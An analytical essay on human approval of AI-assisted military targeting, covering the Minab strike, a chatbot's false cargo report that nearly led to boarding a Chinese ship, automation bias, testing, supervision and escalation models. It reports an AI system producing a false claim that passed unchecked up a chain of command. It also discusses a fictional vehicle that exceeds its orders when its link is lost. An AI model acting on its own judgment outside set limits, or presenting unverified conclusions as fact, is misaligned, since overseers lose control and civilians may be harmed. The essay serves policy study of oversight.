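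Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a closer analysis of the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A search could plausibly have found it, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings. It is less certain that image recognition would have. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures predate two years of rapid improvement. They also concern objects such as vehicles, so they don't measure how well software can notice that a barracks has become a school.

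The inquiry might answer some of this, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and that nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Meanwhile, officers still approving strikes in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

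### Changes after the strike and the September hearing

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, according to Keating. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. Some targeting specialists also want software to automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

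How much this helps depends on where the second check gets its information. Software that reread the old database entry would have found a naval facility again, but software with access to the 2019 note or a public map could have shown the reviewer the contradiction, which a reviewer can assess in a minute. However, officers who know that the software has verified a target may check it less carefully themselves, which is an example of automation bias.

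On September 16, 2026, as the military was giving AI a larger role, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Feldstein made a similar argument to O'Connor, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target and that mistakes will follow.

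Minab supports this warning only in part. The entry was wrong for about a decade, and the people responsible had years to correct it, so the speed of AI did not cause the original mistake. Speed mattered later, because an error in a database harms no one until someone acts on it. A force that strikes ten targets a day can check each old entry first, but one that strikes 1,000 on the first morning and night draws on the whole database at once, including its uncorrected errors.

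Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, also puts less weight on who decides. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

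### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), one of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

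The analyst worked at Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays the account of CNN's sources. The analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the material into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials read the report more closely, learned that AI had produced its contents, and realized the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

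Nobody has said publicly who took that closer look or what made them suspicious. The look may have been a routine check before a dangerous operation, or an odd detail may have made one person doubtful.

A person can usually check a cargo, unlike a militant's hidden loyalties. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and an expert could have judged whether the listed parts had a nuclear use. The commanders had a harder task because the report's normal format hid that its central claim came from a chatbot. Each person up the chain could reasonably assume that the previous person had checked the claim, until someone traced it to its origin.

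Two differences from the other episodes made this error easier to catch. Boarding a ship takes hours to prepare, which left time for a second reading after the first approval. The ship was also Chinese, and the danger of a clash with China gave officials a strong reason to check again. Neither condition applies to a building on a list of 1,000. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred before, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

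### What the missing records would have to contain

The ship is the only one of these cases in which reviewers are known to have stopped the error, and the public learned of it only because four people talked. When reviewers reject a proposed target, there is normally no damage or death for reporters to investigate. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures of review by an unknown amount.

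That makes it impossible to estimate *r* from them. If five wrong attacks become public after a campaign, reviewers may have received 50 invalid nominations and stopped 45, which would make *r* 90% and the approval step very valuable. Or they may have received six and stopped one, for an *r* of about 17%. Distinguishing these cases would require the military's own record of rejected nominations, with the reasons for each. Wrong attacks are also hard to count. The White House called all of its 13,000 targets legitimate, while news organizations documented destroyed civilian buildings. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was killed beside a parked car. Airwars wrote that the US military's admission in his death would be the first time any military had acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes.

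The cases show that a person can approve a gross error even when they have more than a few seconds to decide. They also suggest that extra time helps mainly when reviewers use it to check a source other than the record that contains the mistake. The *Vincennes* crew had correct altitude readings, the Minab planners had access to newer images, and the officials in the ship case checked how the report was made. It is much less clear what a conscientious reviewer could have checked in the Lavender case.

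None of this shows whether AI made targeting better or worse, because nobody fought the same campaign without it. Stale target data is an old problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of it was ten or 20 years old. Even if AI leaves the error rate unchanged, it could increase the harm by speeding up strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes that mistake about every ten days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day makes it about once a day. But if the slower force eventually strikes all the same targets, it makes as many mistakes, unless its officers use the extra days to correct the target list.

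## Ways to keep human control without approving each attack

The error behind the Minab strike was in a database for about a decade, and correcting it there would have protected the school better than a hurried approval could. People can also control a weapon before launch or while it operates. Most alternatives to approving every attack give people a question they may be better able to answer than "is this target valid?"

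| Arrangement | Question the person answers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area, time and number of attacks | What else here could the weapon mistake for its target? | Before launch |
| Supervision with a power to stop | Is the system behaving normally? | During the attacks |
| Design, testing and rules of engagement | Is the system reliable in these conditions, and which errors are tolerable? | Months or years before |
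| Selective review | Which nominations need a person? | Before, then case by case |
| AI help for the reviewer | Which evidence about this target holds up? | At the approval step |

### Limits set before launch

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, recommends combining limits on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision. A commander can restrict what type of object the weapon may attack, where, for how long and with how many munitions. A fail-safe can make the weapon shut down, destroy itself or return if it malfunctions or leaves its area.

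Suppose a commander allows a munition to make one attack on any launcher within two kilometers of the orchard over 20 minutes. If the munition loses its link and finds the first launcher burned out, it can now attack the intact one 200 meters away. Within these limits, the force gets the AI's full speed and needs no link, but the munition must not attack a launcher just outside the circle.

The commander does not judge a picture of the target, but has to know what else in the circle the software could mistake for one. If *c* civilian vehicles an hour cross the area, the software mistakes a share *q* of them for launchers, and the search lasts *t* hours, the chance of at least one wrong match is about

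*P* = 1 − e^(−*cqt*)

If 30 vehicles pass each hour and the weapon misidentifies one in 200, the risk of at least one mistake is 5% in a 20-minute search and 59% in a six-hour one. Closing the road would bring that risk close to zero. Boulanin and colleagues note that forces already control the areas around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defenses with measures such as exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.

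The arrangement fails when the commander is wrong about the area. If the 20 minutes fall on a harvest day with ten times the usual traffic, the risk rises to 39%. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from errors nobody foresaw. With a cap of one attack, a munition that mistakes every hay baler for a launcher can destroy only one baler. The cap has to cover the whole group, because 50 munitions running the same software could otherwise destroy 50 balers.

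Limits of this kind suit weapons aimed at objects better than weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and so become protected by law. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people probably need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances, while weapons aimed at objects might do without it in some narrow cases.

### A supervisor who can stop the system

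With a human on the loop, the AI attacks at its own speed while a supervisor watches and can stop it. If it attacks every 10 seconds and the supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and order a stop, about three more attacks go ahead. The supervisor can therefore end a series of wrong attacks but has little chance of preventing a single one.

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, rather than second-guess individual decisions under fire. To do this, they need to know what normal operation looks like and learn quickly how attacks turned out.

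Even with perfect feedback, a supervisor needs time to notice that a system has become less accurate. Suppose snow raises the share of wrong attacks from 1% to 10%. On average, the first wrong attack after the change comes at the tenth attempt, and there is a 12% chance that none of the first 20 attacks is wrong. When the targets are suspected militants, the supervisor often can't find out whether the people attacked were militants, and can watch only for indirect signs such as a sudden jump in the number of targets nominated.

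People also become less attentive during long quiet periods. Boulanin and colleagues quote a description of Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, describes a related problem that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they have to.

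Adding supervisors helps, but it reduces the labor that autonomy saves. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, propose one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, which would cancel most of the savings.

Jamming can remove the supervisor altogether, so Boulanin and colleagues advise forces that expect it to rely more on limits and fail-safes.

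### How many tests it takes to show reliability

A commander who neither approves nor watches each attack depends on what testers found beforehand. Their question is how often the system goes wrong in the conditions where the force will use it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. Testers who see no wrong attacks in *n* trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they need about 4,700 trials in total.

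Good systems will often fail such a test. A system that errs once in 2,000 attacks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames that show only 30 vehicles may amount to 30 trials, because software that misreads a vehicle in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The bound is then about 10%. The trials must match the conditions of use too, since 3,000 successes over summer farmland are weak evidence of how the software will perform over a town in winter. Proving the same rate separately in four settings takes 12,000 trials. If engineers change the software every month and testers start again each time, they need 100 trials a day for each setting.

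Testers can cheaply run recorded video through the software, but recordings can't show how the munition steers or what it does when it loses sight of a target. They need flights or a simulator to test those behaviors, and a simulator leaves out whatever its makers did not think of.

### Why an adapting enemy breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the trials, but an enemy tries to change that mix. Suppose that one truck in 5,000 carries a pipe rack that the software always mistakes for a launch tube. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen trucks has a 55% chance of including no such truck, so the system may well pass. If the enemy discovers the weakness and fits racks to 20 old trucks parked near five real launchers, 80% of the software's matches there will be wrong, even though the test result was correct for ordinary traffic.

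More trials of the same kind would not solve this, because the enemy needs to find only one weakness. Testers can hire people to try to fool the system and then fix the weaknesses they find, but this does not guarantee that the system will withstand the next trick. Schraagen also warns that AI tested in peacetime may not be robust enough for war, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who calls AI "an economic product of peace" because it relies on large amounts of data and stable judgments, which war disrupts.

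When no human approves each attack, a decoy has to fool only the software, rather than both the software and a reviewer, although reviewers fall for decoys too. A force that drops approval can compensate with tight limits and close monitoring, so that a newly discovered weakness leads to only a few wasted munitions or wrong attacks before somebody stops the system.

### The argument that control belongs in design

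Santoro goes further and argues that people control a military AI system mainly when they design it. In Santoro's example, a report links a threat to a white van. When a white van appears, soldiers must judge it by its movements, its timing and how far its behavior departs from local habits. If those cues are systematic enough to guide people, Santoro reasons, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldiers instead rely on intuition under stress, their override is a poor safeguard.

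In both cases somebody must decide how many harmless vans the force may hit in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Santoro wants senior people to decide this beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is on duty. The AI can then work at full speed and without a communications link. But a badly chosen setting has wider effects than one officer's poor judgment, because it affects every weapon that uses it.

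The argument overlooks cues that people can understand but that are too rare for a model to have learned. A soldier who sees ribbons on the van may realize it belongs to a wedding party, even if no wedding van appeared in the training data. Santoro's firmest claim is narrower and easier to accept. It is that a person under extreme time pressure cannot reliably correct a system without more information than the system has. This claim doesn't apply to Petrov, because he had other information.

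Schraagen defends a similar view by separating two kinds of autonomy. People decide what a weapon is to do and within which constraints, and the weapon selects targets only within them. Schraagen therefore counts even munitions that search for their own targets as under human control, because people programmed the target descriptions. This uses "control" too broadly, because someone who enters "launcher" in a list of targets has not decided whether a particular object is a launcher.

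### Who answers for a wrong attack

If nobody approved the attack, investigators have to look for responsibility in earlier decisions. Santoro points out that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and proposes applying the same distinctions to engineers, buyers and senior officials. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the procedures. An essay from the Hoover Institution compares this to aviation, where crash investigators first establish whether the user or the machine failed, then search the logs to find who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty part.

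Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) are less confident in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warning of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. This is partly because complex battle-management systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can easily explain. An inquiry might find that the engineer, the tester and the commander all followed the rules. Aviation investigators also have advantages that are rare in war, such as access to wreckage and to records the aircraft's operator does not control.

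Boulanin and colleagues raise a legal objection to relying on design alone. Under the law of war, the people who plan and carry out an attack must judge whether its targets are lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and what precautions they can take. These judgments depend on circumstances that an engineer cannot know two years ahead, such as whether a market will be open on the day of the attack, so human involvement in earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

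The objection does not require someone to approve every target. Commanders make a judgment about an attack when they check the road, set a 20-minute limit and launch, but they hardly make one if they accept the factory settings and leave the weapon searching for a month.

### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) tries to fit this kind of delegation into the way armies already work. Many Western forces practice mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper proposes treating capable machines as such subordinates, within limits that testers have certified. The human chain of command would remain responsible.

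They think meaningful human control, with its direct oversight and power to intervene, wastes the machine's speed and gives the enemy a link to attack. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who used it more narrowly. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", which would set out well-bounded actions for an autonomous system beforehand, much as patients leave instructions for future medical care.

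Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that is partly hidden, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey and doesn't need approval. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway and the commander approves it afterward.

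Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative in the service of the commander's purpose, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same reasoning would be alarming in a weapon, because its assigned area would no longer be a limit if it could attack outside that area whenever it could not reach its commander and calculated that the attack served the mission. An armed version would need to separate preferences, which it may trade against one another, from prohibitions, which must hold even if the link is lost and the mission fails.

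The commander also has the new task of assessing whether the machine will interpret an order as intended. Soldiers who hear "avoid delay" share training and experience with the officer who says it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and call shared understanding between people and machines an open research problem. Until someone can measure that understanding, a commander would be safer giving an armed machine narrow orders than broad ones.

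### Reviewing only the uncertain or high-stakes cases

A force can also keep the approval step but send people only some of the nominations, such as those the AI is unsure about or those near a school. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested sorting by confidence on the task of judging whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When the human vote decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%.

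People would then review about 15% of the cases. In the earlier queue of 1.8 nominations a minute, that would cut the mean time for a reviewed nomination from five minutes to about 35 seconds. If the difficult cases took two minutes each to review instead of 30 seconds, the mean would still be about four minutes. The other 85% would not wait for review in either case.

But people never see the mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, so more than half went unreviewed. A force can watch for this by having people check a random sample of the nominations the AI is confident about. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 checks without an error show that fewer than about 1% are wrong, provided the checkers can recognize errors. Sorting by stakes has a similar weakness, because software that relies on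 an old map will not send a target near a new school for review. A separate, current list of protected buildings would help.

The gain also depends on how well the confidence scores pick out errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. People were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Sending exactly those items to people and the rest to the AI would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of data and methods, the best real rules for dividing the items averaged 0.3 percentage points below the more accurate of people or AI alone.

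Even telling people that the AI has passed them a case can change what they decide. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to decide how to treat hospital patients described in short case histories. Without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time in the cases of interest, and wrong AI advice lowered this to 50%. Replacing the advice with a note that the model deferred to the clinician reversed part of the drop, but the clinicians then left more patients untreated who needed treatment. Officers who read "the software is unsure" might likewise reject more valid targets, though many people would prefer that to approving more invalid ones. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, which no real targeting system could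 do.

### AI that helps the reviewer check

Other tools leave every decision with the reviewer and are meant to help them assess more of the AI's outputs. In the earlier case of the man marked as a militant based on 200 weak clues, a second AI, told to argue against the attack, might point out that half the clues were duplicates. The reviewer could confirm that from a few records instead of checking all 200.

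This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

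The debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. A score of 57.6% would also be poor for someone approving attacks. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the score to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Weaker AI models were unreliable judges, so a force could not safely save time by automating the reviewer as well.

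Unlike these debaters, targeting software has users who expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI was usually but not always correct. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and people who consulted it were right on 71%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Seeing arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online grew more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

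How well the tool works depends heavily on what it shows. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it was unsure about. Showing search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Combined with sorting, this raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the verdict along with its reasoning or a confidence score led raters to repeat the AI's mistakes, and a short debate gave no benefit. When the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made their ratings worse.

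Shi and colleagues found the same danger in two other kinds of help. One showed people the AI's three best answers in random order, and the other split the task into parts that the AI mostly filled in. On items the AI got wrong, people answered about 36% correctly without help and only 21–22% with it, although they did better with help on the items it got right. In a test with dangerous plans for AI agents, the share that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one method and 84.9% with the other, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. In an approval step, that would mean people block fewer valid attacks (a higher *h*) and let more wrong ones go ahead (a lower *r*).

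Tools that only look for faults may avoid some of this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to criticize code. People working with these critics found about as many bugs as the critics alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. In targeting, an imaginary fault could block a valid attack, so a reviewer who filters the criticism would be useful.

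None of these experiments involved weapons, and debate may help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate also takes time. The version Carro and colleagues used runs up to 600 words, or about two and a half minutes of reading. That is too long for a Patriot crew, though a headquarters planning the next day's strikes can spare the time.

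## Why states keep or loosen the requirement

Whether a government requires human approval of each attack depends on what problems it thinks approval causes and prevents, and on what it expects its enemies to do. It can keep the requirement even if it has good tests, tight limits and attentive supervisors, or drop it without having any of these.

### What a force gains by dropping approval

The military case for loosening the requirement starts with speed, numbers and jamming. A force that drops approval avoids two limits: on the earlier assumptions, one reviewer can keep up with about 60 drones, and a drone that loses its link cannot attack a new target.

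A rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 gives a rough idea of what those limits cost. If every weapon on each side can aim at any weapon on the other, a force's fighting strength is

*S* = *αN*²

where *N* is the number of weapons and *α* is the rate at which each one destroys enemy weapons. Suppose two forces have 1,000 drones each, and approval halves *α* for one of them. That force needs √2 times as many drones, or 1,414, to match the other. At the $300 that the first Molniyas reportedly cost, the extra 414 drones come to about $124,000, which even a small army could afford. If jamming cut *α* to a tenth, the force would need 3,162 drones, and crews for all of them. Lanchester's rule fits a war in which drones mostly hunt vehicles and soldiers rather badly. Still, it suggests that a force can make up for a moderate delay with numbers much more easily than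 for the loss of most of its links.

Dropping human approval can also protect the force's own people, though not civilians near the target. Crews of small drones often work close to the front, where their antennas attract attacks. If the drone can find its own target, the crew can leave as soon as they launch it.

Some advocates also make a moral case for loosening the requirement. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, has argued that there is no moral high ground in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. A weapon that can tell them apart is better than one that cannot. But Luckey's comparison doesn't help an army decide whether to keep approval, because the army is usually choosing whether the same smart weapon should have a human reviewer.

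### What approval protects

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on personal experience to argue for human judgment. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and the machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

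Since a person approved that attack, the story is poor evidence that approval prevents friendly fire. Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but thinks such software should only inform the decision. Ramos's reason is that intent is hard to judge in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is much less to confuse them.

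Ramos writes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and other prominent figures in defense consider such gaps temporary and expect more data and computing power to close them. Recent progress in AI supports that expectation for recognizing objects. Inferring intent is harder because developers often cannot find out what a person meant to do, and so lack the correct answers they need to train or test the software.

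New conditions also affect software and reviewers differently. Suppose a relief agency brings in 30 trucks of a type the software has never seen, and the software mistakes them for launchers. Reviewers who each recognize such a truck 60% of the time would stop about 18 of the 30 attacks, and they would probably stop most of the others once word of the mistake spread. Software acting alone would attack all 30 trucks unless someone stopped it.

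Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. The Army therefore knew whom to question, although this did not help the wounded. Supporters of looser rules, such as Horowitz, reply that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon also remains accountable. Their argument is convincing when the commander could foresee roughly what the weapon would attack, but much less so when it attacks something nobody had thought of.

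Allies also have reasons to care whether a state keeps human approval. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. A government that fears a repeat may keep its aircraft away from an ally's automatic weapons, or refuse to host those weapons on its territory. A force that dropped approval to gain a few seconds could then lose the support of whole allied squadrons. Those who favor loosening the requirement can answer that allies also want to survive, and that a slow defense would fail to protect their aircraft too.

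### Two states that each choose

Even a government that finds the case for human approval stronger may drop the requirement because it fears that a rival will. A simple game-theory model shows when that fear is enough to make a state drop it. States A and B each either keep the requirement or drop it. The numbers give each state's overall result, counting military gains and the harm from errors, with A's result first.

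| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both drop approval and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and states can end up in it without being reckless or hostile.

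The result changes if the harm from errors outweighs the gain from speed. Suppose a state that drops approval while its rival keeps it gets a payoff of only 2.5, because its weapons hit its own troops and an ally's aircraft. It would then do better to keep approval, so keeping it on both sides is stable. Dropping it on both sides is also stable, since a state that restored approval alone would fall from 2 to 1.

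Which of the two outcomes the states reach then depends on trust. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B keeps approval. A does better to keep it when

3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is as likely as not to cheat will therefore drop approval, even though it would prefer that both kept it.

A state can lower that threshold without any agreement by spending money to protect the link, which makes keeping approval less risky. If relays, fiber-optic cables and extra drones raise A's result from 1 to 1.5 when it alone keeps approval, A needs only to think it more likely than not that B will keep approval.

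Better AI can also lead states to drop approval. As errors become rarer, the result of dropping approval alone might climb from 2.5 to 3.5, and the original dilemma would return. Both states would then drop approval and get 2, unless the result of both dropping it had risen too. They would be better off without approval only if that result passed 3, which is what they get when both keep it. There may be a period in which each state would gain by dropping approval alone, but both would lose if both dropped it.

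Land mines are a real example of a rival's choice weakening restraint. In 2025, five countries near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) moved to leave the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Most other members stayed, which the model would also predict for states with no such neighbor.

In the model, approval is all or nothing, while a real state can keep it for only some weapons. The model also assumes that each government cares only about results. But the law of war binds a state even when its enemy breaks the law, so a government that thinks it cannot attack lawfully without a reviewer should keep the reviewer whatever its rival does.

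### Missile defense, drones and planned strikes

The payoffs differ from one kind of fighting to another, so a single answer for all weapons would fit some of them badly.

| Mission | Main gain from dropping approval | Main risk | Nearest version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense at sea | Stopping attacks too fast for anyone to review | Shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft | No dilemma: both states can gain |
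| Attack drones under heavy jamming | Reaching targets where no link works | Hitting civilians or friendly troops | Dropping alone gives 4 |
| Planned strikes on fixed targets | Seconds out of several hours | Destroying the wrong building, or widening the war | Dropping alone gives 2.5 |

A gun that shoots down incoming missiles does little harm to a state that launches none. If both navies use such guns, both may be safer than if neither did, so the result of both dropping approval could be above 3. This helps explain why automatic ship defenses have been in service for decades with little protest. The argument is weaker near airports and busy flight paths, where the weapon can easily encounter an aircraft that is not attacking anyone.

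Drone warfare comes closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Russia has already launched drones that nobody could contact in flight, and Ukraine has tested weapons that choose targets without a link to an operator. Even so, a payoff of 4 for dropping approval may be too high for the missions that crews fly today, since doing so could add hits on at most 20% to 30% of those flights. The temptation to drop approval is greatest on missions that crews do not yet attempt.

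Dropping approval saves almost no time in a planned strike on a headquarters or an airfield, and planners often have days or weeks to check a fixed target. Errors can also do serious harm, as Minab showed. Mobile missile launchers are an exception because they may matter as much as an airfield and move within minutes.

### How fast systems could escalate by accident

Approval also gives people a chance not to answer an attack. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed robot boats. One boat mistakes a signal flare for a missile and fires. The other side's boats detect the shot and fire back, and each reply is *k* times as large as the attack before it. If a reply takes *τ* minutes, then after *t* minutes the latest reply is

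*k*^(*t*/*τ*)

times as large as the first shot. Let *k* be 1.5, and suppose the two governments need ten minutes to reach each other and order a halt. If officers approve each reply and take five minutes over it, the fighting has grown 2.25-fold by then. If software replies every 30 seconds, it has grown about 3,300-fold, or would have if the boats had not run out of ammunition.

Speed does this only when *k* is above 1. If each reply is 20% smaller than the last, the exchange dies out, and faster systems end it sooner. Designers could reduce the danger by programming weapons to answer with less force than they received, but a commander whose boats are sinking may change that setting. Officers who review each reply can also lower *k*, because they may notice that the first shot came from one boat in a quiet sea and decide not to answer it.

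Scharre has warned of a "flash war" between autonomous weapons, which no outside authority could pause. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, automated selling helped drive US share prices down by more than 5% within minutes. The fall slowed after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices then largely recovered.

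No two states have yet fought each other with fully autonomous forces, so there is little evidence from war. RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, though a single game cannot show how likely this is.

Uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If a pilot had died, the pressure to retaliate would have been much greater. The calming effect comes from having nobody on board, however closely humans control the aircraft, so a state can get it without giving up human approval.

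Fast defenses may also help prevent accidental escalation. A commander who trusts an automatic system to stop incoming missiles has less reason to shoot first than one who could lose missiles while waiting for an officer to approve an interception. Approval is therefore most useful against accidental escalation when it applies to attacks on the other side's forces, and least useful when it slows the defense of one's own.

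### Why states treat nuclear launch separately

For nuclear weapons, most of the arguments for loosening the requirement become arguments for keeping it. A leader would face only one or a few launch decisions, so no queue of target nominations can form. A wrong launch could kill millions of people and provoke a nuclear reply, and no number of correct launches could offset that harm. Testers also have no record of real nuclear attacks to check the software against, only exercises and false alarms like Petrov's.

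The best argument for loosening the requirement is that a human may not have time to decide. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, argued in a 2019 essay that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system. They hoped this would deter an enemy from trying to destroy American leaders before those leaders could give an order. But a country with missile submarines at sea does not have to answer within minutes, because the submarines would probably survive the attack. It can also arrange for surviving officers to take over the decision. Both options preserve the threat of retaliation without exposing the country to a software error.

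The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear launches. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the United States and China, and both gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want an automated launch.

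The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections. It also leaves open how far AI may shape what a leader believes. In 1983 a computer produced the alarm and a person decided what to report. If an AI system gives a president a false warning with a few minutes to act, the president still controls the decision but may base it on an output that nobody can assess in time.

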